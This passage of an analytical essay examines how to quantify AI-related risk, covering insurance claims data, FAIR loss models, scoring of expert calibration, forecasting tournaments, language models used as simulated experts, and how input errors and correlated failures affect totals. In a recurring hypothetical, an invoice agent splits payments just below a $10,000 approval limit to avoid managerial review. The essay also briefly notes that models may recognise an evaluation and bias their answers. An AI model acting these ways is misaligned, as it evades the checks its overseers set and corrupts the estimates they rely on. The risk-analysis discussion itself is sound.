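Even these numbers go out of date. Coalition's average claim fell by 19% in one year, and Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that businesses face twice the risk of a cyber incident that they did five years ago. A model calibrated on the older rate would now underestimate the risk by half. Claims records also leave out losses that policies don't cover. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones Explains*, Jones credits insurers with good information about the effects of breaches but not with "great information about probabilities".

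AI has far fewer losses to count. In a 2026 article, Kovrr says that a company's own incidents are "almost always insufficient" for calibration and that public breach data skew towards severe or high-profile events. (Kovrr adds that the skew "overestimates the rarity" of severe losses, but a record full of severe events would normally make them look too common.) It recommends using claims records and incidents at comparable companies instead.

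Those records may grow slowly. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that most insurers have decided, at least for now, that they can't insure AI liability, and that those that do offer cover are "pricing uncertainty instead of risk". An insurer that excludes AI losses gives up the chance to collect data on them. Coalition, by contrast, thinks most AI risk belongs in cyber and technology policies, which would produce claims to learn from. Access to the models is another obstacle. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that a model outsiders can't evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced".

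In addition, the part of the figure best supported by data may be a small share of the total. According to Kovrr, the direct costs of an incident, such as investigation and recovery, are the easiest to estimate from past incidents, but indirect losses, such as departing customers and delayed projects, "often dwarf direct costs".

Kovrr's list of six failure modes includes agents that make unauthorised decisions in pursuit of broad goals, so an analyst using it might well have considered that the manufacturer's invoice agent could split payments. Telemetry could count the agent's payments just below the $10,000 limit. But to estimate how often an agent will split an invoice it should have held, the manufacturer would need records from many similar agents, or an expert's opinion.

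The most direct test of a loss model is to compare its past figures with what happened next. Kovrr's article describes the model's data and simulations but reports no such comparison. A single customer could hardly make one, but a vendor with many customers could. If the company with 100 systems expects one incident a year and has exactly one, the true average could still plausibly be anywhere from one in 40 years to more than five a year. A vendor with 500 such customers would expect 500 incidents a year, and if it counted 1,500, it would know its model was wrong.

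Guo and colleagues ran a similar test for cyber incidents. They combined public incident records with more than 500 features of each organisation, and trained models to predict which types of incident it would have and how many. The additional features improved the predictions, and the models could predict with reasonable accuracy whether an incident would occur. Predicting the number of incidents remained "a challenge", and the models did not estimate financial losses. Some of the useful features were measures of customer reviews, which no inventory of systems would contain.

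### What a range can state

In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just "Guessing"?*, Jones defends estimates with an example from talks and classes. Jones asks someone in the room to estimate the speaker's height. The person says about six feet, but won't bet $1,000 on it. Asked for a range they would bet their life on, they offer something like one inch to ten feet. With more thought, they could narrow that to between five and a half and six and a half feet. Jones considers such an estimate objective, even without a tape measure, because somebody else could prove it right or wrong.

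The example shows why giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. But checking Jones's height takes a minute with a tape measure, while checking a 1% annual incident rate takes many years or many companies. Jones acknowledges that estimating cyber risk is different, but argues that the differences don't matter because people who have to set priorities can't avoid measuring. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but not a reason to believe that the true value lies inside the range.

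A larger simulation also can't make up for a poor range. Kovrr recommends tens of thousands of trials per scenario because the results of smaller simulations shift from one run to the next. For the company with 100 systems, an average over 1,000 simulated years would typically be off by about $60,000 through chance, and an average over 100,000 years by about $6,000. Uncertainty about the incident rate leaves a range of more than $5 million in the estimate, and extra trials don't narrow it.

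A range also covers only the scenarios in the model, so honest ranges for the three scenarios the manufacturer's team wrote down would still have left out the split payments.

### The reply to the charge of guesswork

The FAIR Institute's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* recounts a conversation that Jones, its author, has had several times with sceptics who dismiss an analysis as guesswork. The analyst asks whether the sceptic has ever consulted the company's experts about lost revenue or the cost of responding to an incident. When the sceptic says no, the analyst asks how the sceptic chooses a risk rating now, and the sceptic usually gives a nervous chuckle. Jones adds that the lack of hard data "applies equally to qualitative measurements", such as ratings of high, medium or low.

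This is a good answer to somebody who would otherwise rate risks by instinct. FAIR requires analysts to write down their assumptions, and a colleague can challenge a written estimate of 1% more easily than a feeling. This helps only if people can see the assumptions, which is why Jones objects to proprietary models. Kovrr seems to accept the principle, since it says serious platforms document their methods and let customers test the results under other assumptions.

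However, the reply only compares the figure with an unstated judgement, and both could be badly wrong. Publishing the figure can also be harmful if a board trusts a sum of money more than it would have trusted the opinion behind it. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones FAIRCON Message to Cyber Risk Management Profession*, Jones warns that it is easy to produce "numbers that will look reasonable to the uninitiated, but which can't be defended", and that decision-makers suffer the consequences. Jones has also told banks to "get over this notion of precision", according to *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*.

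A sceptic can also use the observations without the figure. A company that finds a VPN login page open to the internet can close it because companies with such pages have three to four times as many incidents. It still has to judge whether closing the page is worth the trouble, but it doesn't need an estimate of its annual loss.

### Observable indicators instead of judged likelihoods

If judged likelihoods are the weak point, a company could try to do without them. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes 64 factors that an assessor can document or verify. For bias, the assessor checks whether anyone has tested the system for it, how diverse the people the system affects are, and whether it has had bias incidents before, instead of estimating the likelihood of one.

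Likelihood and impact each start at 1 on a five-point scale, and as a rule of thumb each relevant factor adds one level. If a system has many users and handles data that are both sensitive and valuable, those three factors raise the impact of a data leak to at least 4. The assessor also rates the company's safeguards from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings:

Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

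Suppose an assessor gives the manufacturer's invoice agent a likelihood of 3, an impact of 4 and a control effectiveness of 3. The score is 3 × 4 × 0.4 = 4.8. If a second assessor thinks one more likelihood factor is relevant, the score rises to 6.4, a third higher. A perfect rating for control effectiveness brings the score to zero however dangerous the system is, and any likelihood factor after the fourth changes nothing because likelihood is already at the top of its scale.

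The framework therefore still relies on judgement, but in different places. Murphy and Matthews chose the factors and the rule that each adds one level. The assessor decides which factors are relevant, may give partial weight to some, and rates the safeguards. Murphy and Matthews don't claim to have eliminated subjectivity, and they say the framework still needs testing in real organisations. But it does make disagreements easier to locate, since two assessors can compare their answers factor by factor.

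Equal weights are probably wrong, given how much the effects of security measures differ in the insurers' data. Analysts can correct the weights when they have enough data on outcomes. Marsh McLennan's study found that the measurements most strongly correlated with incidents counted for relatively little in Bitsight's overall rating, and Bitsight planned to revise the rating partly on that basis. To do the same for the 64 AI factors, somebody would have to score many companies on them and then record which ones later had losses.

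## When an expert's probability deserves trust

The $2 million estimate for the company with 100 AI systems relies on a 1% incident rate, which is one expert's opinion. Some people estimate probabilities very accurately, though, and researchers have developed ways to identify them. These methods compare people's predictions with what happened, which is easy for next week's rainfall but hard for an epidemic that somebody causes with AI's help.

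### Probability as a price

A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something. One way to define it is by the bets the person would accept. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if the manufacturer's invoice agent pays a forged invoice this year. An expert who would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 20 cents has a subjective probability of 20% that this will happen.

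Suppose an expert would pay 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the agent pays a forged invoice, and 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1, so the expert loses 10 cents whatever the agent does. A person's probabilities are coherent if no combination of such bets guarantees a loss, which requires them to obey the ordinary rules of probability.

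Anyone can check coherence without knowing anything about invoices, but it is a weak test. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance that an agent will pay a forged invoice and a 1% chance that it won't is coherent, even if agents of this kind almost never pay forged invoices. Calibration is a stricter test. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, they happen about 20% of the time, and the true values fall inside the forecaster's 90% ranges about 90% of the time. One event isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster is calibrated, since an event with a 20% chance will sometimes happen.

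Even a calibrated forecaster may be of little use. Imagine three forecasters who each give a probability of an incident for 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which go on to have one:

| Forecaster | Systems | Stated probability | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| B | 100 flagged as risky | 11% | 11 |
| B | the other 900 | 1% | 9 |
| C | the same 100 | 40% | 11 |
| C | the other 900 | 5% | 9 |

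A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is more informative, meaning that B's probabilities separate the risky systems from the safe ones. If the company can inspect only 100 systems, it would find 11 of the 20 that will have incidents by using B's forecasts. Using A's, it would have no reason to choose one system over another and would find about two.

C is as good as B at choosing which systems to inspect, but C is badly calibrated and would have told the company to expect 85 incidents. The company would get a better estimate of the total loss from A.

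### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for testing experts before relying on them. The analyst asks the experts questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

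These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst counts the share that actually fell in each and calculates how far the two sets of shares diverge:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share that should fall in interval i and sᵢ is the share that did. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have diverged at least this much by bad luck. For N questions, the analyst gets it by looking up 2N × I in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, the scores look like this:

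| True answers in the four intervals | Answers inside the 90% range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

An expert could get a good score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures how narrow, or informative, the ranges are. Each expert's weight is accuracy multiplied by informativeness, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy dominates because it can vary by a factor of thousands, while informativeness usually varies much less. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

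Most experts do badly on this test. In a 2018 article, *Expert Elicitation*, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies in which 320 experts answered questions about their own subjects. Of the experts, 227 had accuracy scores below 0.05, which a calibrated expert would get only one time in 20. The other 93, or 29%, passed.

Weighting experts by performance helps, but less than it first appears. Colson and Cooke's *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison overstates the benefit because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When Colson and Cooke used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the result, performance weights won on the combined measure in 26 studies. The performance-weighted answers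 were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less statistically accurate.

A company could run a simple version of this test before asking an expert how often the invoice agent will cause a loss. It could ask for 90% ranges on figures it can check, such as how many payments the agent made last month, how many a manager rejected, and how many were within $500 of the approval limit. An expert whose ranges miss half of the answers probably gives ranges that are too narrow for losses too. Passing would be weaker evidence that the expert's loss estimates are reliable, because knowing how many payments an agent makes is different from knowing how it will behave when no manager is available.

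### What practice can achieve

People can get better at estimating probabilities. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people gave probabilities for political events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Organisers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in a 2016 paper that tournament training lasting less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. The best performers, whom the organisers called superforecasters, were good enough that researchers still recruit them for studies of AI.

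The tournaments also provide evidence that precise probabilities are more accurate than broad categories, contrary to the view that a judged probability of 14% is false precision and that an honest analyst would say "very unlikely". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts to the middle of categories, including the seven that US intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

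Replacing a risk figure with a verbal category can lose substantial information. The intelligence category "very unlikely" runs from 5% to 20%, so a 6% annual chance of an incident and a 19% chance would get the same label. If the incident would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $120,000 a year in the first case and $380,000 in the second.

This evidence refutes the claim that a number must be arbitrary because it came from someone's judgment. But rounding reduces accuracy only if the exact figure reflected some knowledge. The tournament forecasters worked on hundreds of questions that were settled within months, and they saw their scores. If an expert has never found out whether an estimate of this kind was right, nobody knows whether rounding 14% to "very unlikely" makes the estimate less accurate.

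### Nine experts on AI-assisted ransomware

The most detailed attempt to get such numbers for AI misuse is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated AI's effect on one of them, in which organised criminals break into a small company, copy and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

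The experts followed a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first worked alone and gave four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. They then read each other's reasons, discussed them in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and revised their estimates alone. They did not have to agree, because a simulation combined their answers. Each run of the simulation picked one expert at random and used that expert's numbers throughout, so every expert had equal weight, unlike in Cooke's method.

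The questions tied the risk to AI test results. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and BountyBench is a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts assumed that a given exercise was the hardest an AI could solve, then estimated how likely criminals using that AI were to succeed at one step of the attack. Other questions covered the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each would attempt per year, and the damage. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty.

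The answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. For quantities, the experts also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference is mechanical, since a probability can't exceed 100% and a number of attackers has no such limit. But some of it came from disagreements about how criminals work. Some experts thought AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Others replied that the main barrier for newcomers was getting accepted by an established gang, not technical skill, and one such gang had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.

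The experts' stated uncertainty was also a poor guide. An expert who knows that their answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert's ranges followed this pattern, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert's estimate for criminals with AI was a third of the figure for criminals without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

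This measure compares the experts only with each other, so all nine could be wrong, as the study acknowledges. For now, the study advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. In a post called *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers also wonder whether splitting the problem into so many small questions improved the final estimate.

A smaller pilot shows what a discussion does to such estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked seven experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI. All of them received the same starting figure of 25% for a group without AI. They worked in two groups and gave these final answers:

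| Hardest exercise the AI can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The last three rows are based on only five people. Group A reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard exercises would help them greatly. Group B reasoned that exercises are much tidier than real attacks, so an AI's ability to solve them is weak evidence that it would help with a real attack.

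Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group. For the four-hour exercise, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, close to colleagues' 60%. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard an exercise was to whether it resembled a real network. If the researchers had run only Group B, they would have seen two experts give 38% for the hardest exercise, and might have taken that agreement as a sign that the number was reliable.

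More time and a clearer question would have removed some of the disagreement. The experts had 15 minutes per exercise, and several asked how well defended the victim was, or whether the AI could solve the exercise every time or just once. But the main dispute is about how much people can infer about real crime from a test result, and neither group could look up the answer.

### Language models as experts

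Nine experts spent weeks or months on one risk model, so Murray and colleagues simulated experts for the other eight models. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer.

On the ransomware model, where simulated and human experts could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplies the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts were also sometimes incoherent, because they estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help criminals less, even though it was assumed to solve all the easier tasks too.

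In two of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable tools could hinder skilled attackers, but the shape of the estimated ranges also contributed to the effect. The estimates for attackers without AI had long tails of very large values, which pull the average up. For attackers with AI, the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, so the average could fall even if their best guess didn't.

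In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. The two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the other agents' average score would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

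The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn that these ranges are not calibrated confidence intervals. Treating them as 90% ranges in a risk model would understate the uncertainty in everything calculated from them.

Five simulated experts also provide far fewer than five independent opinions. In the first round of a ransomware exercise, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panel exchanged views, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Adding a second model therefore reveals more about how uncertain the answer is than adding a sixth character.

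One real advantage of simulated experts is that researchers can inspect their reasoning and ask again. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their panels' estimates of ransom payments were too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human experts' median. Running a human panel again would have taken months.

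Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do, so success at the first is limited evidence about the second. Agreement with human experts is also limited evidence, because it indicates accuracy only if those experts were right. On the malware questions from the pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

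The September 2026 workshop report by Jackson and colleagues raises a further worry that estimates from simulated experts are circular, because an AI model would be helping to decide how dangerous AI models are. Its answers reflect its training data, and more capable models may recognise that they are taking part in an evaluation and bias their answers. The report doesn't reject simulated experts, because people who understand both AI and a field such as virology are scarce and expensive. It recommends combining simulated experts with human oversight and testing them much more.

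*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of May, the top human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still beat every individual AI forecaster on live questions about world events, although the AI forecasters were steadily improving. Claims that AI had caught up mostly relied on questions that were already settled.

### Forecasts about AI that have been checked

The Forecasting Research Institute has the longest record of comparing forecasts about AI with outcomes. Its 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and included shorter-term questions that could be checked. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the experts were equally accurate overall.

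Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute reports that the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores AI reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. If the results were independent, those numbers would give about a 2% chance of all three. But all three results depended on the same general progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to three.

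The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a newer panel, which it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was imminent. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the nine months to spring 2026, members of the same panel raised their expectations of AI's impact.

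Forecasts for a single year have done better in some respects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. The combined forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

It would be natural to conclude that experts underestimate AI and that their estimates of harm are therefore too low as well. The best test so far points the other way. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the language models of mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the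 result:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI helped a little. But four successes out of about 77 is hard to reconcile with the 21 that the median forecaster expected, and even harder with the 31 that the virologists expected. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but were furthest from the result, though that ranking is uncertain because only 17 of them took part.

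In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters made the opposite error, expecting AI to improve on tests more slowly than it did. They predicted that language models would gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, in 2030 at the earliest. Some of these abilities already existed when the study came out, according to the summary *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*.

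Forecasters in these two studies therefore underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated what people would achieve with its help. The cyberattack experts had to judge this same step, from a test score to a real attack. The laboratory result fits Group B's view that real work is messier than exercises, but it comes from biology novices using mid-2025 models, and newer models could lead to a different result. After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

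### Where feedback runs out

The same 77 people also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the top of that range was 200 times the bottom.

What happens in 2028 will probably do little to show which forecaster was closer to the truth. If no such outbreak happens, the forecaster who said 0.005% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.995%, and the one who said 1% will have given it 99%, so the result would favour the first by a factor of only 1.01. If the true chance stayed the same each year, it would take about 300 years without an outbreak to make 1% look implausible by the usual statistical standard. An outbreak would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but the estimate is supposed to help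 prevent one.

A good record on questions with known answers may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster on other questions. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 most accurate forecasters of the laboratory trial still disagreed widely about the risk of the outbreak. Their median estimate was lower, at 0.18%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Learning the result also had a modest effect. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also became much more similar, but the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the result. The malware pilot shows that people who exchange views can converge on different numbers depending on whose views they see.

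Forecasting skill probably carries over in part from one subject to another. Somebody who has learned to give wide enough ranges, and to start from how often similar things have happened, is likely to do so with any question. But forecasting political events well doesn't teach anyone how a virus spreads or what an AI agent does when its instructions conflict. Jackson and colleagues treat it as an open question whether superforecasters can estimate how much an AI's ability would help at a particular step of a cyberattack.

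Experts can check their estimates against outcomes for only some of a company's AI risks. An expert who estimates how many employees will paste client data into a chatbot next month can see the count a month later and improve. Experts can also learn this way from estimating how many payments an agent will send to a manager, or how many simulated attacks it will resist. But an expert who says there is a 1% chance per year that one particular agent will cause a $2 million loss may never find out whether the number was right, unless companies with similar agents pool their records.

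For catastrophes, there may be no records to pool. Jackson and colleagues note that this creates a dilemma, because a risk model can't be shown to be valid until outcomes have tested it, and waiting for those outcomes defeats the model's purpose. They also argue that researchers turn to experts partly because existing tests of AI measure the wrong things, and that relying too heavily on experts moves the uncertainty into the experts' judgement without reducing it.

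One of their suggestions is to validate a model in parts. The laboratory trial did this for one step on the way to an outbreak, replacing forecasts that ranged from 16% to 40% with a measured 5.2%. Experts still estimate how many people would try to make a dangerous virus and how far it would spread if they succeeded.

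## How errors in the inputs carry through to the total

A total can be much more or much less accurate than its inputs, depending largely on whether the errors in the inputs tend to go in the same direction. The main argument against figures like the $2 million estimate, which critics often shorten to "garbage in, garbage out", is that the total is no more reliable than the frequencies and severities behind it, because those are opinions and calculation adds no information to an opinion. The critics are right that calculation adds no information, but their conclusion about the total doesn't follow.

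### The case against FAIR

In TaoSecurity's *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), security specialist Richard Bejtlich compared FAIR to Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration. To calculate a force, a person needs the law to be true and real measurements of the mass and acceleration. If those two numbers are arbitrary, so is the calculated force. Bejtlich thought FAIR might or might not describe reality correctly, but he saw no evidence that it required anything better than arbitrary inputs.

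*Modelling cyber risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, quotes Rohan Amin, then JP Morgan's chief information security officer, describing modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess".

One reader replied to Bejtlich that a best guess isn't arbitrary. The reader argued that if analysts enter their best estimates, FAIR returns the best risk estimate available from what they know, which can be improved only by adding information or changing the model. Another reader, John Rodenbiker, answered that the industry knew too little for anyone to tell its guesses from arbitrary numbers.

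Calibration tests can settle that dispute for some experts and some questions. But Resilience's *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate* points out that FAIR has no built-in calibration test. If a loss that the model called unlikely happens, the analyst can always reply that it was a rare event the model had allowed for. Resilience has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells its own risk models and checks them against insurance claims.

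### Errors in a sum

Suppose a company adds up 100 expected losses of about the same size, and each estimate is typically off by 100%. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error of the sum is √100 = 10 times the error of one item, but the sum is 100 times as large as one item, so the total is off by only about 10%.

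A shared bias doesn't cancel. If all 100 estimates are twice as high as they should be, the total is too, and adding more items doesn't help. Most real cases are somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two items, and each of n items is typically off by 100%, the total is typically off by

100% × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

| Correlation between errors | Error of the total, 100 items | Error of the total, 10,000 items |
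|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even a weak correlation between the items' errors removes most of the benefit of a long list. The items also need to be of similar size for their errors to largely cancel out. If one item makes up half of the total and is off by 100%, the total is typically off by about 50%, even if the rest are accurate.

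The errors in the inputs to a company's risk figure are probably correlated, because the same few experts and datasets supply many of those inputs. Resilience cites a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. It concludes that estimates from public breach databases start out too low on severity. The bias could also go the other way, because companies may mainly keep quiet about small breaches, and Kovrr thinks that public records overrepresent severe ones. Either way, everyone who uses the records inherits the same bias.

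Errors affect comparisons between risks differently from the total. If every estimate is double what it should be, the company still ranks its risks in the right order, which supports the claim by FAIR's proponents in *Modelling cyber risk* that FAIR helps banks prioritise. Independent errors of 100% would scramble the order even though they nearly cancel in the total. Bejtlich also accepted a modest use for risk formulas that doesn't require accurate inputs, showing that risk falls when one factor falls and the others stay the same.

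### Errors in a product

Within a single scenario, analysts multiply more than they add. A company might estimate its annual loss from chatbot leaks like this:

50,000 pastes × 1% with client data × 1 in 500 of those leaking × $100,000 per leak = $100,000

Suppose each of the four numbers is equally likely to be double or half the true value. In six of the 16 possible combinations, two numbers are too high and two are too low, so the errors cancel exactly. In eight, the result is off by a factor of four. In the other two, all four errors go in the same direction and the result is off by a factor of 16, so the true loss would be either $6,250 or $1.6 million.

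If n factors are each typically off by a factor of k, their product is typically off by a factor of k^√n when the errors are independent, and k^n when they all go in the same direction. With four twofold errors, the product is typically off by a factor of 2² = 4 in the first case and 2⁴ = 16 in the second. An expert who is generally too worried about AI may well overestimate the share of pastes with client data, the chance of a leak and its cost, which brings the error closer to sixteenfold.

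Telemetry can replace one of these estimates, the number of pastes, with a count. This lowers the typical error from fourfold to about 3.3-fold if the errors are independent, and from sixteenfold to eightfold if they all go in the same direction. Most of the error is in the factors that telemetry doesn't measure.

### A missing system and a wrong rate

If the company overlooked 20 of its 100 AI systems, its estimate would fall only from $2 million to $1.6 million. But if the judged 1% rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the correct figure is either $0.2 million or $20 million. The company would have to overlook 90 systems for omissions alone to make the estimate ten times too low, assuming the overlooked systems are no riskier than the others.

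One expert applied the same 1% to every system, so the error in that rate doesn't cancel. The company could instead ask 100 specialists to judge one system each. If their errors were independent, the total would be far more reliable than any single answer. But the specialists would probably have read the same reports and heard about the same few incidents, so the table above suggests that their errors would cancel much less than independent errors would.

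### Systems that fail together

Even if the 1% rate is right, the estimate can mislead a company whose systems fail together. Suppose all 100 depend on one AI model, and a fault in it makes every system fail at once. The expected annual loss is still $2 million, but the company now faces a 1% chance of losing $200 million.

The middle column below shows a milder case that may be more realistic. A tenth of each system's 1% risk comes from a fault that would hit all 100 systems, and the rest comes from independent faults.

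| | All failures independent | A tenth of the risk shared | All systems fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of at least one incident | 63% | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of losing $10 million or more | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of losing $200 million | practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

The first two columns are almost identical except in the last row. A company with the shared fault has a 98% chance of going 20 years without seeing it, so it could hardly ever tell from its own records that the failures aren't independent. If $200 million would bankrupt the company, the last row matters more than the other three.

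Uncertainty about the failure rate can have a similar effect even when the systems fail independently. Suppose the expert thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The average is still 1% and the expected loss is still $2 million, but the chance of losing at least $10 million rises from 0.3% to 1.7%, because the higher rate would apply to all 100 systems.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the question of whether a group of agents can exceed an institution's tolerance for risk when each agent looks acceptable on its own. The right-hand column shows that it can. No single system can lose more than $2 million in an incident, so a manager who reviewed the systems one at a time might approve all of them.

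Insurers have the same problem across their customers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price correlated losses from the failure of an AI provider. If 10,000 policyholders rely on one provider, the insurer has far fewer than 10,000 independent risks.

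Losses can also accumulate in ways that don't involve a shared provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists events that hit many unrelated systems, such as a change in legal doctrine that makes more companies liable, and harmful interactions between different companies' agents. A provider can also change many customers' risks at once by withdrawing a popular model. But providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, so a fault in one family need not disable everything the provider sells.

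A good inventory could help here by recording which model each system uses. The vendor's name alone would not be enough, since two vendors may build on the same model. In that case, switching from one to the other may leave the exposure unchanged, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

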